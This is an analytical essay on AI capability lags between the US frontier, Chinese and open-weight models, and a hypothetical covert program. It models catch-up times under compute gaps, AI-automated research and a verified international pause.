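The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used a statistical method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself reported, V4 looked only two months behind.

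CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and some of them are not public. In one, models had to rewrite software tools in a different programming language. V4 scored 44 percent and the best American model 78 percent. On several well-known mathematics and science tests, V4 was within a few points of the leaders.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, made the Chinese lag look shorter than its seven-month average since 2023. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. On the ECI, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier, or 6.1 months when comparing trend lines. On another popular index, which gives more weight to agents and short coding tasks, it was only about a month and a half behind.

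The same analysis estimates that Chinese developers will reach the present American frontier, set by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release. That delay is longer than the six-month lag because the Chinese trend line rises more slowly. More recently, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

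Open-weight models are a closely related case, since many of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI found that they lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. An open model counted as having caught up if its score was not clearly worse than an older closed model's, given the uncertainty in both scores. If it had to score higher, the lag was six months.

The lag has been longer in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a gap of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, and in September it listed about 7 months on a visual test that involves assembling IKEA furniture. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from short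 tasks and the higher one from multi-step simulated attacks on whole networks.

Epoch AI also found that in August 2025, models that fit on a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer. The developers also trained these models on far larger machines, so this finding is weak evidence about what someone with one chip could develop.

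### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, one needs the compute ratio as well as the lag. Public estimates allow four rough comparisons.

DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and GPT-5, released four months earlier, took about 16 times as much. The frontier had passed V3.2's ECI score seven and a half months earlier. According to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the United States has 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China has 14 percent.

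Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, made the open-weight models in AISI's and Epoch AI's recent cyber comparisons. In 2025, Z.ai and MiniMax together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to run on one consumer chip, took about 1/120 as much compute to train as GPT-5.

| Follower and leader | Compute ratio | Lag from formula, algorithms 3× a year | Lag from formula, algorithms 10× a year | Measured lag |
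|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 | 16 | 12 months | 8 months | 7.5 months |
| China and the United States | 5 | 7 months | 5 months | 7 months on average |
| Z.ai and Anthropic | More than 10 | More than 10 months | More than 7 months | 4 to 7 months (cyber) |
| Consumer-chip models and GPT-5 | 120 | 21 months | 15 months | 6 to 12 months |

The formula gives lags of roughly the right size, but at threefold progress it overestimates the lag in three cases. Distillation could explain much of the difference. For DeepSeek, a saving of about 3-fold would make the predicted lag match the measured one, and that is within the range Ho considers plausible. The consumer-chip models would need a saving of around 16-fold, which probably reflects the benchmarks more than distillation.

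The fit for China as a whole is partly luck. National totals include chips that no frontier developer uses, and the two countries may divide their chips among developers differently. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is also speculative. Using Grok 4 as the frontier model instead would raise DeepSeek's ratio from 16 to about 120, though xAI probably used much of Grok 4's compute inefficiently.

### Why a covert program would probably be further behind

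A covert program is likely to be much shorter of compute, relative to the frontier, than any of these followers has been. The ratio of frontier compute to theirs is mostly between 5 and 20. For a program with 500,000 H100e, it would be 40 to 400, and it would keep rising if the program could not obtain new chips.

Followers can also learn from the leading models' output. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output, and The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, made a similar accusation against Moonshot. A covert program could try the same thing through front companies. But 100 billion tokens is a lot of text to collect without drawing attention, and developers could reserve their best models for customers they trust.

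DeepSeek can also rent chips from cloud companies and learn from the thousands of outsiders who use its models, but a covert program could not safely do either.

The measured lags probably understate how far even the followers are behind the open frontier. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading developers do not always release their strongest models. Those unreleased models are also part of the open frontier.

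The formula applies to models that the program trains itself, but it may not need to train its own. As long as some developer publishes the weights of a model that is four to seven months behind the frontier, a covert program can download it and lag by no more than that. Its shortage of chips would then limit how many copies it could run and how much it could improve the model. Stealing a model would have the same effect, and Pilz and colleagues include competitors and governments among those who might steal a model's parameters. A lag of one or two years is therefore realistic only if declared developers stop publishing strong models and protect their own from theft.

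### What a tenfold gap means

A tenfold gap in effective compute is about ten months of progress at the rates in the original example. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year on the ECI since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so ten months of progress is about 12 points. That is the difference between GPT-5 (150, released in August 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (162, released 11 months later).

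*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tries to express the difference in human terms for AI that already matches top professionals. A tenfold gain in effective compute might bring three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and better in quality by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession.

The last figure comes partly from exams. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on tests such as the American law school entrance exam, and GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. Redwood Research calls the estimate speculative and gives it huge error bars. The estimate also assumes that the same relationship between effective compute and performance continues beyond the best humans.

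Taken at face value, a 40-fold gap corresponds to nearly two standard deviations in ability. If the frontier's AI were as good as the best person in a profession of two million, the covert program's would be about as good as the 2,000th best, who is still an excellent researcher. But the frontier would also have about six times as many copies, each working 1.4 times as fast.

The lag looks larger when measured by the length of tasks that AI can complete. According to scaling01, the length of software task that the best models can finish half the time has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in ten months. A program 2.2 years behind would have AI that could handle tasks only about a hundredth as long as the frontier's. If the frontier's models could do a task that takes a programmer a month, the program's could do one that takes about two hours.

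Averages can also hide sharp differences on particular tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Kimi K3 did not manage this in any of them, although it was only about five months behind on the ECI.

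## Would AI that does AI research narrow the gap or widen it?

People have done most of the research behind the trends so far, but AI models are doing a growing share. A covert program can't recruit openly and risks a leak with every person it hires, so it could benefit from running copies of a model instead. But both the copies and the experiments they design need chips, which the program is short of.

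### How much AI speeds up research now

The best outside evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers only one company. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

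The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

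METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

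If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this speed-up by working backwards from METR's result. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.) Capabilities depend on training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms take labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows as before, labor must speed up by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that AI speeds up labor around tenfold today. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

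The Redwood Research essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly gives a best guess that making research labor four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast.

Cotra's calculation holds the growth of experimental compute at its old rate, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that it stayed there. A company whose researchers suddenly test ideas much faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt:

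speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times the labor makes research 3.5 times as fast on the same chips, and ten times as fast with ten times the compute. After counting the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. The argument depends on what Anthropic had reason to do, but if it is right, a covert program that copied Anthropic's AI without its chips would speed up much less than Anthropic did.

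### What the agents can do alone

OpenAI's agents help much more with some research tasks than with others. In October 2026, they completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so these success rates are weak evidence of how the agents would do on the tasks researchers kept for themselves.

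In July 2026, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to measure what AI agents achieve alone. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people start to give better value than the agent. From interviews with two experienced contestants, METR estimated that a 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave several models a recent record to improve and spent more than $10,000 on agents in total. Their horizons were between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up in a second test, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real ones.

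*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but reaches only the lower branches. The robot clears those with little effort, leaving few apples for a second robot of the same kind. If this is right, a covert program running last year's agents would mostly rediscover what the frontier's agents found last year.

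The result is already dated, though. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matches its predecessor's performance with 26 percent fewer steps on average and wastes less effort on dead ends, which should lengthen its horizon.

In most of METR's runs, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, since the agents had constant access to four servers of H100s and ran many experiments they probably didn't need. A program with few chips would ration them more carefully. Still, the experiments cost more than running the AI researcher, even though they used a tiny model that trains in under two minutes.

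### What a covert program would spend on AI researchers

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Assuming an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $2,400 pays for 40 of them around the clock. A covert program with 500 researchers using AI at the median rate would need 20,000 H100e, or 4 percent of a stock of 500,000. If all 500 used as much as OpenAI's heaviest users, it would need nearly 40 percent. List prices include a profit margin, so the true need is lower.

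A covert program could therefore run enough AI to get today's level of help, but full automation would take more compute. Redwood Research guesses that when AI can do all of a leading company's research, the company will be able to run about 20,000 copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person and about as good as the tenth-best human scientist in the field. That is equivalent to a million scientists. By that estimate, a covert program with a fortieth of the company's compute could run 500 copies, equivalent to 25,000 scientists, far more than any secret laboratory could recruit.

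The copies and their experiments would compete for the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. It also quotes OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, though that share probably started very small.

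### Progress that feeds on itself

The case for a narrower gap begins with the fact that better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into a model of research much like the one in the earlier section on scale:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × F(E, L)^λ, with L = A × K / c

A is again the quality of the algorithms, β is how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ is how much extra research effort speeds up progress. F combines compute for experiments (E) with research labor (L). Once AI does all the labor, L depends on K, the compute set aside to run AI researchers, and c, the compute one researcher needs. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers the same chips can run.

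Whether AI that does AI research accelerates progress depends on how well labor can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing experiments by choosing and designing them better. Progress then accelerates on a fixed stock of chips if λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, the researchers have to wait for experiments, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

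Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which implies a σ of 2.58. But the companies' models were growing too. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of a company's largest model, instead of raw compute, σ came out at about zero, which would mean that labor cannot replace experiments at all.

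Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right, and their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, are too few to settle it. For lack of better figures, they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The newer estimate is that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The two sources may define research differently, but an error that large could easily change the result.

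The second version is also less discouraging for a covert program than it looks, because progress there depends on how many experiments a program can run near the size of its own models. A program that trains models a hundredth the size of the frontier's can run as many such experiments as the frontier does with a hundredth of the compute. It would be slowed mainly if it needed to test methods at a scale it couldn't reach.

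Cunningham and colleagues avoid σ by estimating how much each gain in capability improves research. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on the ECI. To keep progress from slowing as ideas get harder to find, those 6.5 points must also make research about 2.7 times as productive, a gain of 15 percent per point. The researchers estimate from staff surveys and similar reports that each point has raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, progress would still slow if compute and staff stopped growing.

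That was in September 2026, and they think the figure has been rising. In a separate note, METR (2026) lists things that might stop an acceleration, including shortages of data, training compute, experiments and computing power for running AI, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The November assessment likewise found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) In its September post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI is more cautious and expects overall progress to lag behind gains in coding and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

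A covert program might get a temporary boost even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new architectures. Improvements that take little compute to check suit a program with few chips, but some of them soon reach a limit. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's peak speed, research can at most double that share.

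### Why the leader could still pull away

Self-feeding progress works for the leader too, and the leader has more chips to feed it. The difference depends on the research elasticity, e, which is how strongly the speed of research responds to compute:

speed ∝ compute^e

A program with 1/400 of the frontier's compute works at 1/20 of the frontier's speed if e is 0.5 and at about 1/6 if e is 0.3.

| Frontier's compute ÷ program's | Program's speed if e = 0.3 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 1 |
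|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/40 |
| 400 | 1/6 | 1/20 | 1/400 |
| 8,000 (400 at first, then three years without new chips) | 1/15 | 1/90 | 1/8,000 |

Automating AI research probably raises e, the exponent on compute. While people do the research, only the experiments depend on compute, and e is 0.45 in Greenblatt's formula. A covert program with as many researchers as the frontier but 1/400 of the compute then works at 1/15 of the frontier's speed. When AI does the research, the number of researchers also depends on compute, so the program has 1/400 as many. The exponents on compute and researchers add up to 1, so the program's speed falls to 1/400 of the frontier's.

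An e of 1 is almost certainly too high. It would mean that 400 researchers working in parallel achieve as much as one who thinks 400 times as fast, and Cotra points out that a team of ten does not get ten times as much done per hour as one person. Whitfill and Wu account for this with a discount, λ. If AI does all the work in their model and both sides start with the same algorithms, e equals λ for any value of σ, because the smaller program has fewer researchers and fewer experiments in the same proportion. Gan assumes an elasticity of 0.5.

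The argument over ideas and experiments matters less to the relative speed of two automated programs than one might expect. How it is resolved determines whether progress can take off on a fixed stock of chips. If it can, the larger program takes off sooner. Suppose the leader needs six months to go from automated research to some much higher level of capability. With 1/400 of the compute and no outside help, the covert program would need about ten years if e is 0.5 and about three years if e is 0.3.

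The leader has other advantages that compound. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better models earn more money, which buys more chips, which produce better models. A covert program has no customers, and it couldn't safely buy more chips even if it had the money. Its AI researchers would probably be worse too, unless it had copied the leader's best model. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a tenfold gap in effective compute is about 15 ECI points. At 9 percent a point, research with the leader's AI would be about 3.6 times as productive as research with the program's.

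Copying would still help, but the same delay in copying would leave the program further behind. If algorithms improved two and a half times as fast as the historical threefold a year, a seven-month delay would put the program behind by a factor of 5 instead of about 2. The delay might also grow, since companies now do research with models they have not released.

As before, the same gap amounts to fewer years when the frontier moves faster. If AI doubled the frontier's overall pace and the pace then stayed constant, the lag at a 400-fold gap in compute would be 1.1 years instead of 2.2.

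AI that does AI research probably widens the gap while the frontier keeps moving. But it would also let the covert program do research much faster than a small human staff could, and that speedup becomes the more important effect if an agreement holds everyone else back.

### Why the starting date matters

An agreement can stop declared developers from building better models, but it can't reliably remove existing ones. A government planning to cheat could keep a copy of its best model, or steal one, before inspections begin. The later the agreement starts, the more of the covert program's research the copy can do.

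With the same stock of chips, a covert program can do research faster if the agreement begins later, because the program can copy a more capable model. Suppose the program has 200 researchers. If the agreement begins before AI helps much, the program has only their labor. If it begins when the copied model can make each of them ten times as fast, Greenblatt's formula gives a 3.5-fold speedup in research. If it begins when the model can do all the research, and the program can run the equivalent of 25,000 scientists, the speedup is about 14-fold. This last figure is generous, because it values many parallel copies as highly as a few very fast ones and takes no chips away from experiments.

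The AI Futures Project argues for starting Plan A early because it considers covert programs much more worrying if the deal begins once AI has automated coding, or later. In its scenario, the deal starts about a year before that point. The group thinks the outlook is very good then and would be even better with an earlier start.

AI research may be automated before the scenario's 2029 deal. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon meet its own threshold for AI "dramatically" accelerating progress, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If these schedules hold, the dangerous copy would already exist when a 2029 agreement began, and its security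 before the signing would matter as much as the inspections afterwards.

### A dangerous model still needs chips to run

A covert program that obtained such a model would still need chips to run it. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers use, and so can accomplish far more with the same model. A government with a stolen model and few chips would be closer to the customers' position.

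How much protection this offers depends on the task. Planning a single cyberattack or helping to design a pathogen might take only a few copies of the model. Defending a country's networks, running a large share of an economy or outpacing a rival's weapons research would take thousands, and chips used for these tasks couldn't be used to improve the model. On Redwood Research's numbers, the covert program would have 500 copies, compared with 20,000 at a single declared company.

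Better software also loosens this limit. If the compute needed to run a model of a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, and the program can obtain or reproduce the improvements, the chips that run 500 copies at the start could run 20,000 after about three years and four months.

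## How soon could it catch up if an agreement stops the frontier?

Once an agreement stops the frontier, the covert program has a fixed target, and its catch-up time depends on its own speed:

catch-up time = log10 R / (p + q)

- R is the frontier's compute divided by the program's when the frontier stops.
- p is the program's yearly gain from better algorithms, in orders of magnitude.
- q is its yearly gain from more or better chips.

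With a ratio of 400 and a fixed stock of chips, the program must make up 2.6 orders of magnitude. If its algorithms improve threefold a year (0.48 orders of magnitude), catching up takes about five and a half years, even though the program was only 2.2 years behind when the frontier stopped. At 60 times a year, the highest of MIRI's averages, it takes a year and a half. If restrictions on research slow the improvement to 1.3 times a year, it takes almost 23 years.

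| Program's algorithms improve each year by | R = 40, fixed stock | R = 400, fixed stock | R = 8,000, fixed stock | R = 400, chips renewed within a fixed power budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 14 years | 23 years | 34 years | 10 years |
| 1.6 times | 7.8 | 13 | 19 | 7.4 |
| 3 times | 3.4 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 60 times | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

While the frontier was moving, faster algorithms left the ratio between the two sides unchanged. Once an agreement stops the frontier, they help the covert program catch up, because the declared developers may not use them to build anything stronger. The program's rate of progress therefore affects the catch-up time far more than it affected the lag. For rates between 3 and 60 times a year, the lag at a ratio of 400 varied only from 2.2 years to one year, whereas the catch-up times in the table differ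 by a factor of 15.

The ratio of 400 compares the program with the whole world. A single developer trained the model that the program has to match, so 40 may be a better measure of the gap. But an agreement may let declared developers continue for a few years before it stops them, as Plan A does. If the program gets no new chips for three years, a ratio of 400 grows to roughly 8,000.

Chip supply affects the catch-up time most when algorithms improve slowly. If they improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, a steady supply of more efficient chips cuts the catch-up time from 23 years to 10. If the program instead loses 5 percent of its chips a year and cannot replace them, catching up takes 28 years.

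A program with a fixed target can also take longer over each training run. A year-long run uses 3.65 times as much compute as a hundred-day run. If progress is threefold a year, the longer run lets the program finish about five months sooner. If progress is only 1.3-fold a year, even a four-year run would in theory save more than six years, though a government might not want to commit its entire hidden stock to one model for that long.

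### Why the pace would probably drop

The best objection to assuming a rate like 60 times a year is that researchers measured such rates while the leaders were still releasing stronger models and new methods, so followers could copy the methods and train on the models' output. The more common objection, that nobody has seen such a rate last, is weak here because the program needs it for only a year and a half.

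After the stop, a covert program can still learn from existing methods and models, but it gets few new ones from outside. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that an American slowdown would likewise leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

Those who comply with an agreement might still make some progress. One AI Futures Project proposal would pause development by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The project notes that people would still find ways to run existing models with less compute. If those methods spread, a covert program could run more AI researchers on the same chips.

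Fast early progress makes little difference if the pace then falls. A program with a ratio of 400 that improved threefold in the first year and 1.3 times a year afterwards would need about 20 years to catch up, whereas projecting the first year's pace forward would give an estimate of five and a half years.

### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan's model of a leading and a following country shows how this slowdown works. The follower's speed has two parts:

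speed = a + δG

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the capability gap, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. As the gap closes, diffusion contributes less, until the follower advances only at speed *a*.

If the leader halts with a gap of G0, the gap after t months is:

G(t) = (G0 + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

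T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG0 / a

The quantity u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If a is zero, the follower never fully catches up, because each month it closes the same share of the remaining gap.

To compare T* with the leader's head start, Gan supposes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. The raw lead in months is then G0 / (a + δG0), the time the follower would need if it kept its initial speed. The ratio between the two is:

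T* / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

This is always greater than one and grows with u, so a stopped leader stays ahead for longer than its raw lead suggests, especially if the follower had been relying on the leader's ideas.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It expects catching up to take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Calibrating to a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up implies that u is about 3.9 and that diffusion closes 13 percent of the gap each month. The follower closes the first 69 percent of the gap in six months and needs another six for the remaining 31 percent.

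The share of the follower's initial progress attributed to diffusion depends heavily on the assumed lead. If the follower takes 12 months to catch up, that share is 94 percent for a four-month lead but only 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

In the full model, speeds also change over time. Both countries' compute doubles every six months, and because the research elasticity is 0.5, their research capacity from compute doubles every year. Better AI also speeds up research, by a factor of ten across the model's capability scale. The scale runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and an unrestricted leader takes 18 months to cross it. Fitting this version to the same six and 12 months gives diffusion's 81 percent share mentioned earlier, with diffusion closing 10.6 percent of the gap a month.

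Halving diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen it only to 13.3 months, because compute has little time to grow in a year. This growth matters much more over longer periods.

A leader can also avoid being overtaken without going at full speed, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's calibration, the leader needs to devote only about 0.9 percent of its compute to capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But at that pace the gap shrinks almost to nothing, leaving the leader hardly any time to react if something goes wrong.

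### The time left to respond

If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes later, the capability gap is the same as on the first day of the pause, but the follower has more compute, so it catches up sooner. Gan calls this the agreement's clock. A follower that resumes at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, one that waits a year needs 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7 months.

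The leader has to detect the violation and restart its own program before the follower overtakes it. Suppose inspectors take ten months to notice the cheating. That is soon enough if the follower began on the first day of the pause, but if it began a year in, it would already have overtaken the leader. A pause with a fixed inspection schedule therefore becomes less safe over time, even if both countries obey it and their visible capabilities never change.

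Gan then calculates how long both governments would find the agreement worth keeping. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other fails to respond in time. Gan derives these payoffs from assumptions about the value of survival and control of the future, the costs, and the chance of catastrophe. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances, and 40 percent if both do.

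A cheat that the other side catches in time leads to a race, worth 1.0. Honesty pays as well as cheating if the chance of being caught in time is about 32 percent:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5

Inspectors have to search harder to have a 32 percent chance of finding a violation in a shorter window, and that costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so it will pay no more than that for monitoring. At the assumed price, 1.5 buys enough monitoring to find an ongoing violation in about 18 months on average, which gives a 32 percent chance of finding it within 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

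The result assumes that the pause is due to last 36 months, that a country can restart immediately, and that the follower always has 12 months to answer cheating by the leader. Changing these and other inputs moves the date a great deal:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
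| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's time to answer the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The example also uses lower chances of catastrophe than the rest of the paper, where a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that risk, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The leader's threat to restart the race becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement is then worth keeping only until month 10.4.

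Month 18.9 therefore illustrates how the clock works, but it is a poor guide to how long a real agreement would last. It also relies on a low standard of safety, since a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat leaves a 68 percent chance that one succeeds. Reducing the chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for in the example.

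Being overtaken might not be decisive either. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen frontier after a year, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, even if it waits out the full 36 months. When the leader restarts, its compute has grown 64-fold since the pause began. The follower has had nobody to copy since it moved ahead, and its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same date and level of capability. This cheat therefore fails if all that matters is who finishes first, but the month 18.9 result applies if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because the follower could attack with it.

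### More than a decade in Plan A

The AI Futures Project expects a covert program to be much slower than that. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which China hides 1.5 percent of its compute and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The project calculates that this AI would need somewhat more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI research rapidly speeds itself up, and give China a decisive advantage.

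One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, was baffled that a covert program would need more than ten years to do one year of work when it can read all the declared developers' research. The reader had inferred from the scenario's covert branch that the program would reach the level of top human experts in 2043 and superintelligence in 2044. Without an agreement, the scenario has superintelligence arriving about a year after the deal would have taken full effect.

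The AI Futures Project's reply was mainly about the covert program's shortage of compute. It agreed that leaked algorithms could help the program. That risk is one of the main reasons Plan A calls for declared developers to improve their models mostly by adding compute, which a covert program cannot copy.

The arithmetic supports the reply. Greenblatt's formula uses an exponent of 0.45, so a covert program with 1/200 of the frontier's research compute would work at about 1/11 of the frontier's speed. It would need about 11 years to do one year of the frontier's work.

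A second check suggests that the estimate may overstate how quickly the covert program would catch up. By 2035, the scenario's declared developers train models with around 60,000 times the compute that the program could use in a hundred days. They then pause at the level of top human experts until 2040. If a model at that level really takes that much compute, the program has to make up 4.8 orders of magnitude between 2035 and 2043. It would have to improve about fourfold each year while most of the world's AI research is at a standstill. Longer training runs and AI researchers of its own would help a little, but a small, isolated program seems unlikely to improve that fast.

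In the same comments, the AI Futures Project suggested a much lower rate for Plan S, one of the scenario's alternatives, in which governments shut down advanced AI development altogether. It imagined a covert program with 100,000 chips that gains one or two orders of magnitude from algorithms between 2030 and 2040. That is 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, close to the range suggested earlier for a program under research restrictions. By 2040 this program is still a few years away from fully automating AI research.

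Another commenter doubted that the chips would last, because GPUs mostly seem to break after about five years of use. The failure rates discussed earlier are lower, but even at 5 percent a year, only 60 percent of the original chips would survive a decade, and at 15 percent, only 20 percent would.

### Why one rival needs a year and the other a decade

Both figures originally come from the AI Futures Project, which says in the same document that China could catch up in a year and that an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. The group sees no contradiction, because the one-year figure assumes that only the United States pauses while China races openly with all its chips. Gan applies that figure to a rival that breaks a mutual pause, which is closer to a covert program but still different in several ways.

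The first difference is that the two estimates have different endpoints. Gan's 12 months is the time the follower needs to reach the level where the leader stopped, while Plan A's decade is the time a covert program needs to reach superintelligence. If the leader never restarted, the follower in Gan's equations would reach the top of the capability scale after about four years. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore disappears when the endpoints are similar.

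The rest comes largely from the growth of compute. The table shows what Gan's equations give with other inputs. All the followers start six months behind a leader that has just automated machine learning engineering and then stops for good. Only the 12-month catch-up time in the first row is Gan's own result.

| Follower | Its compute after the stop | Time to reach the stopped frontier | Time to surpass human scientists in every field |
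|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's follower | Doubles every six months | 1 year | 4 years |
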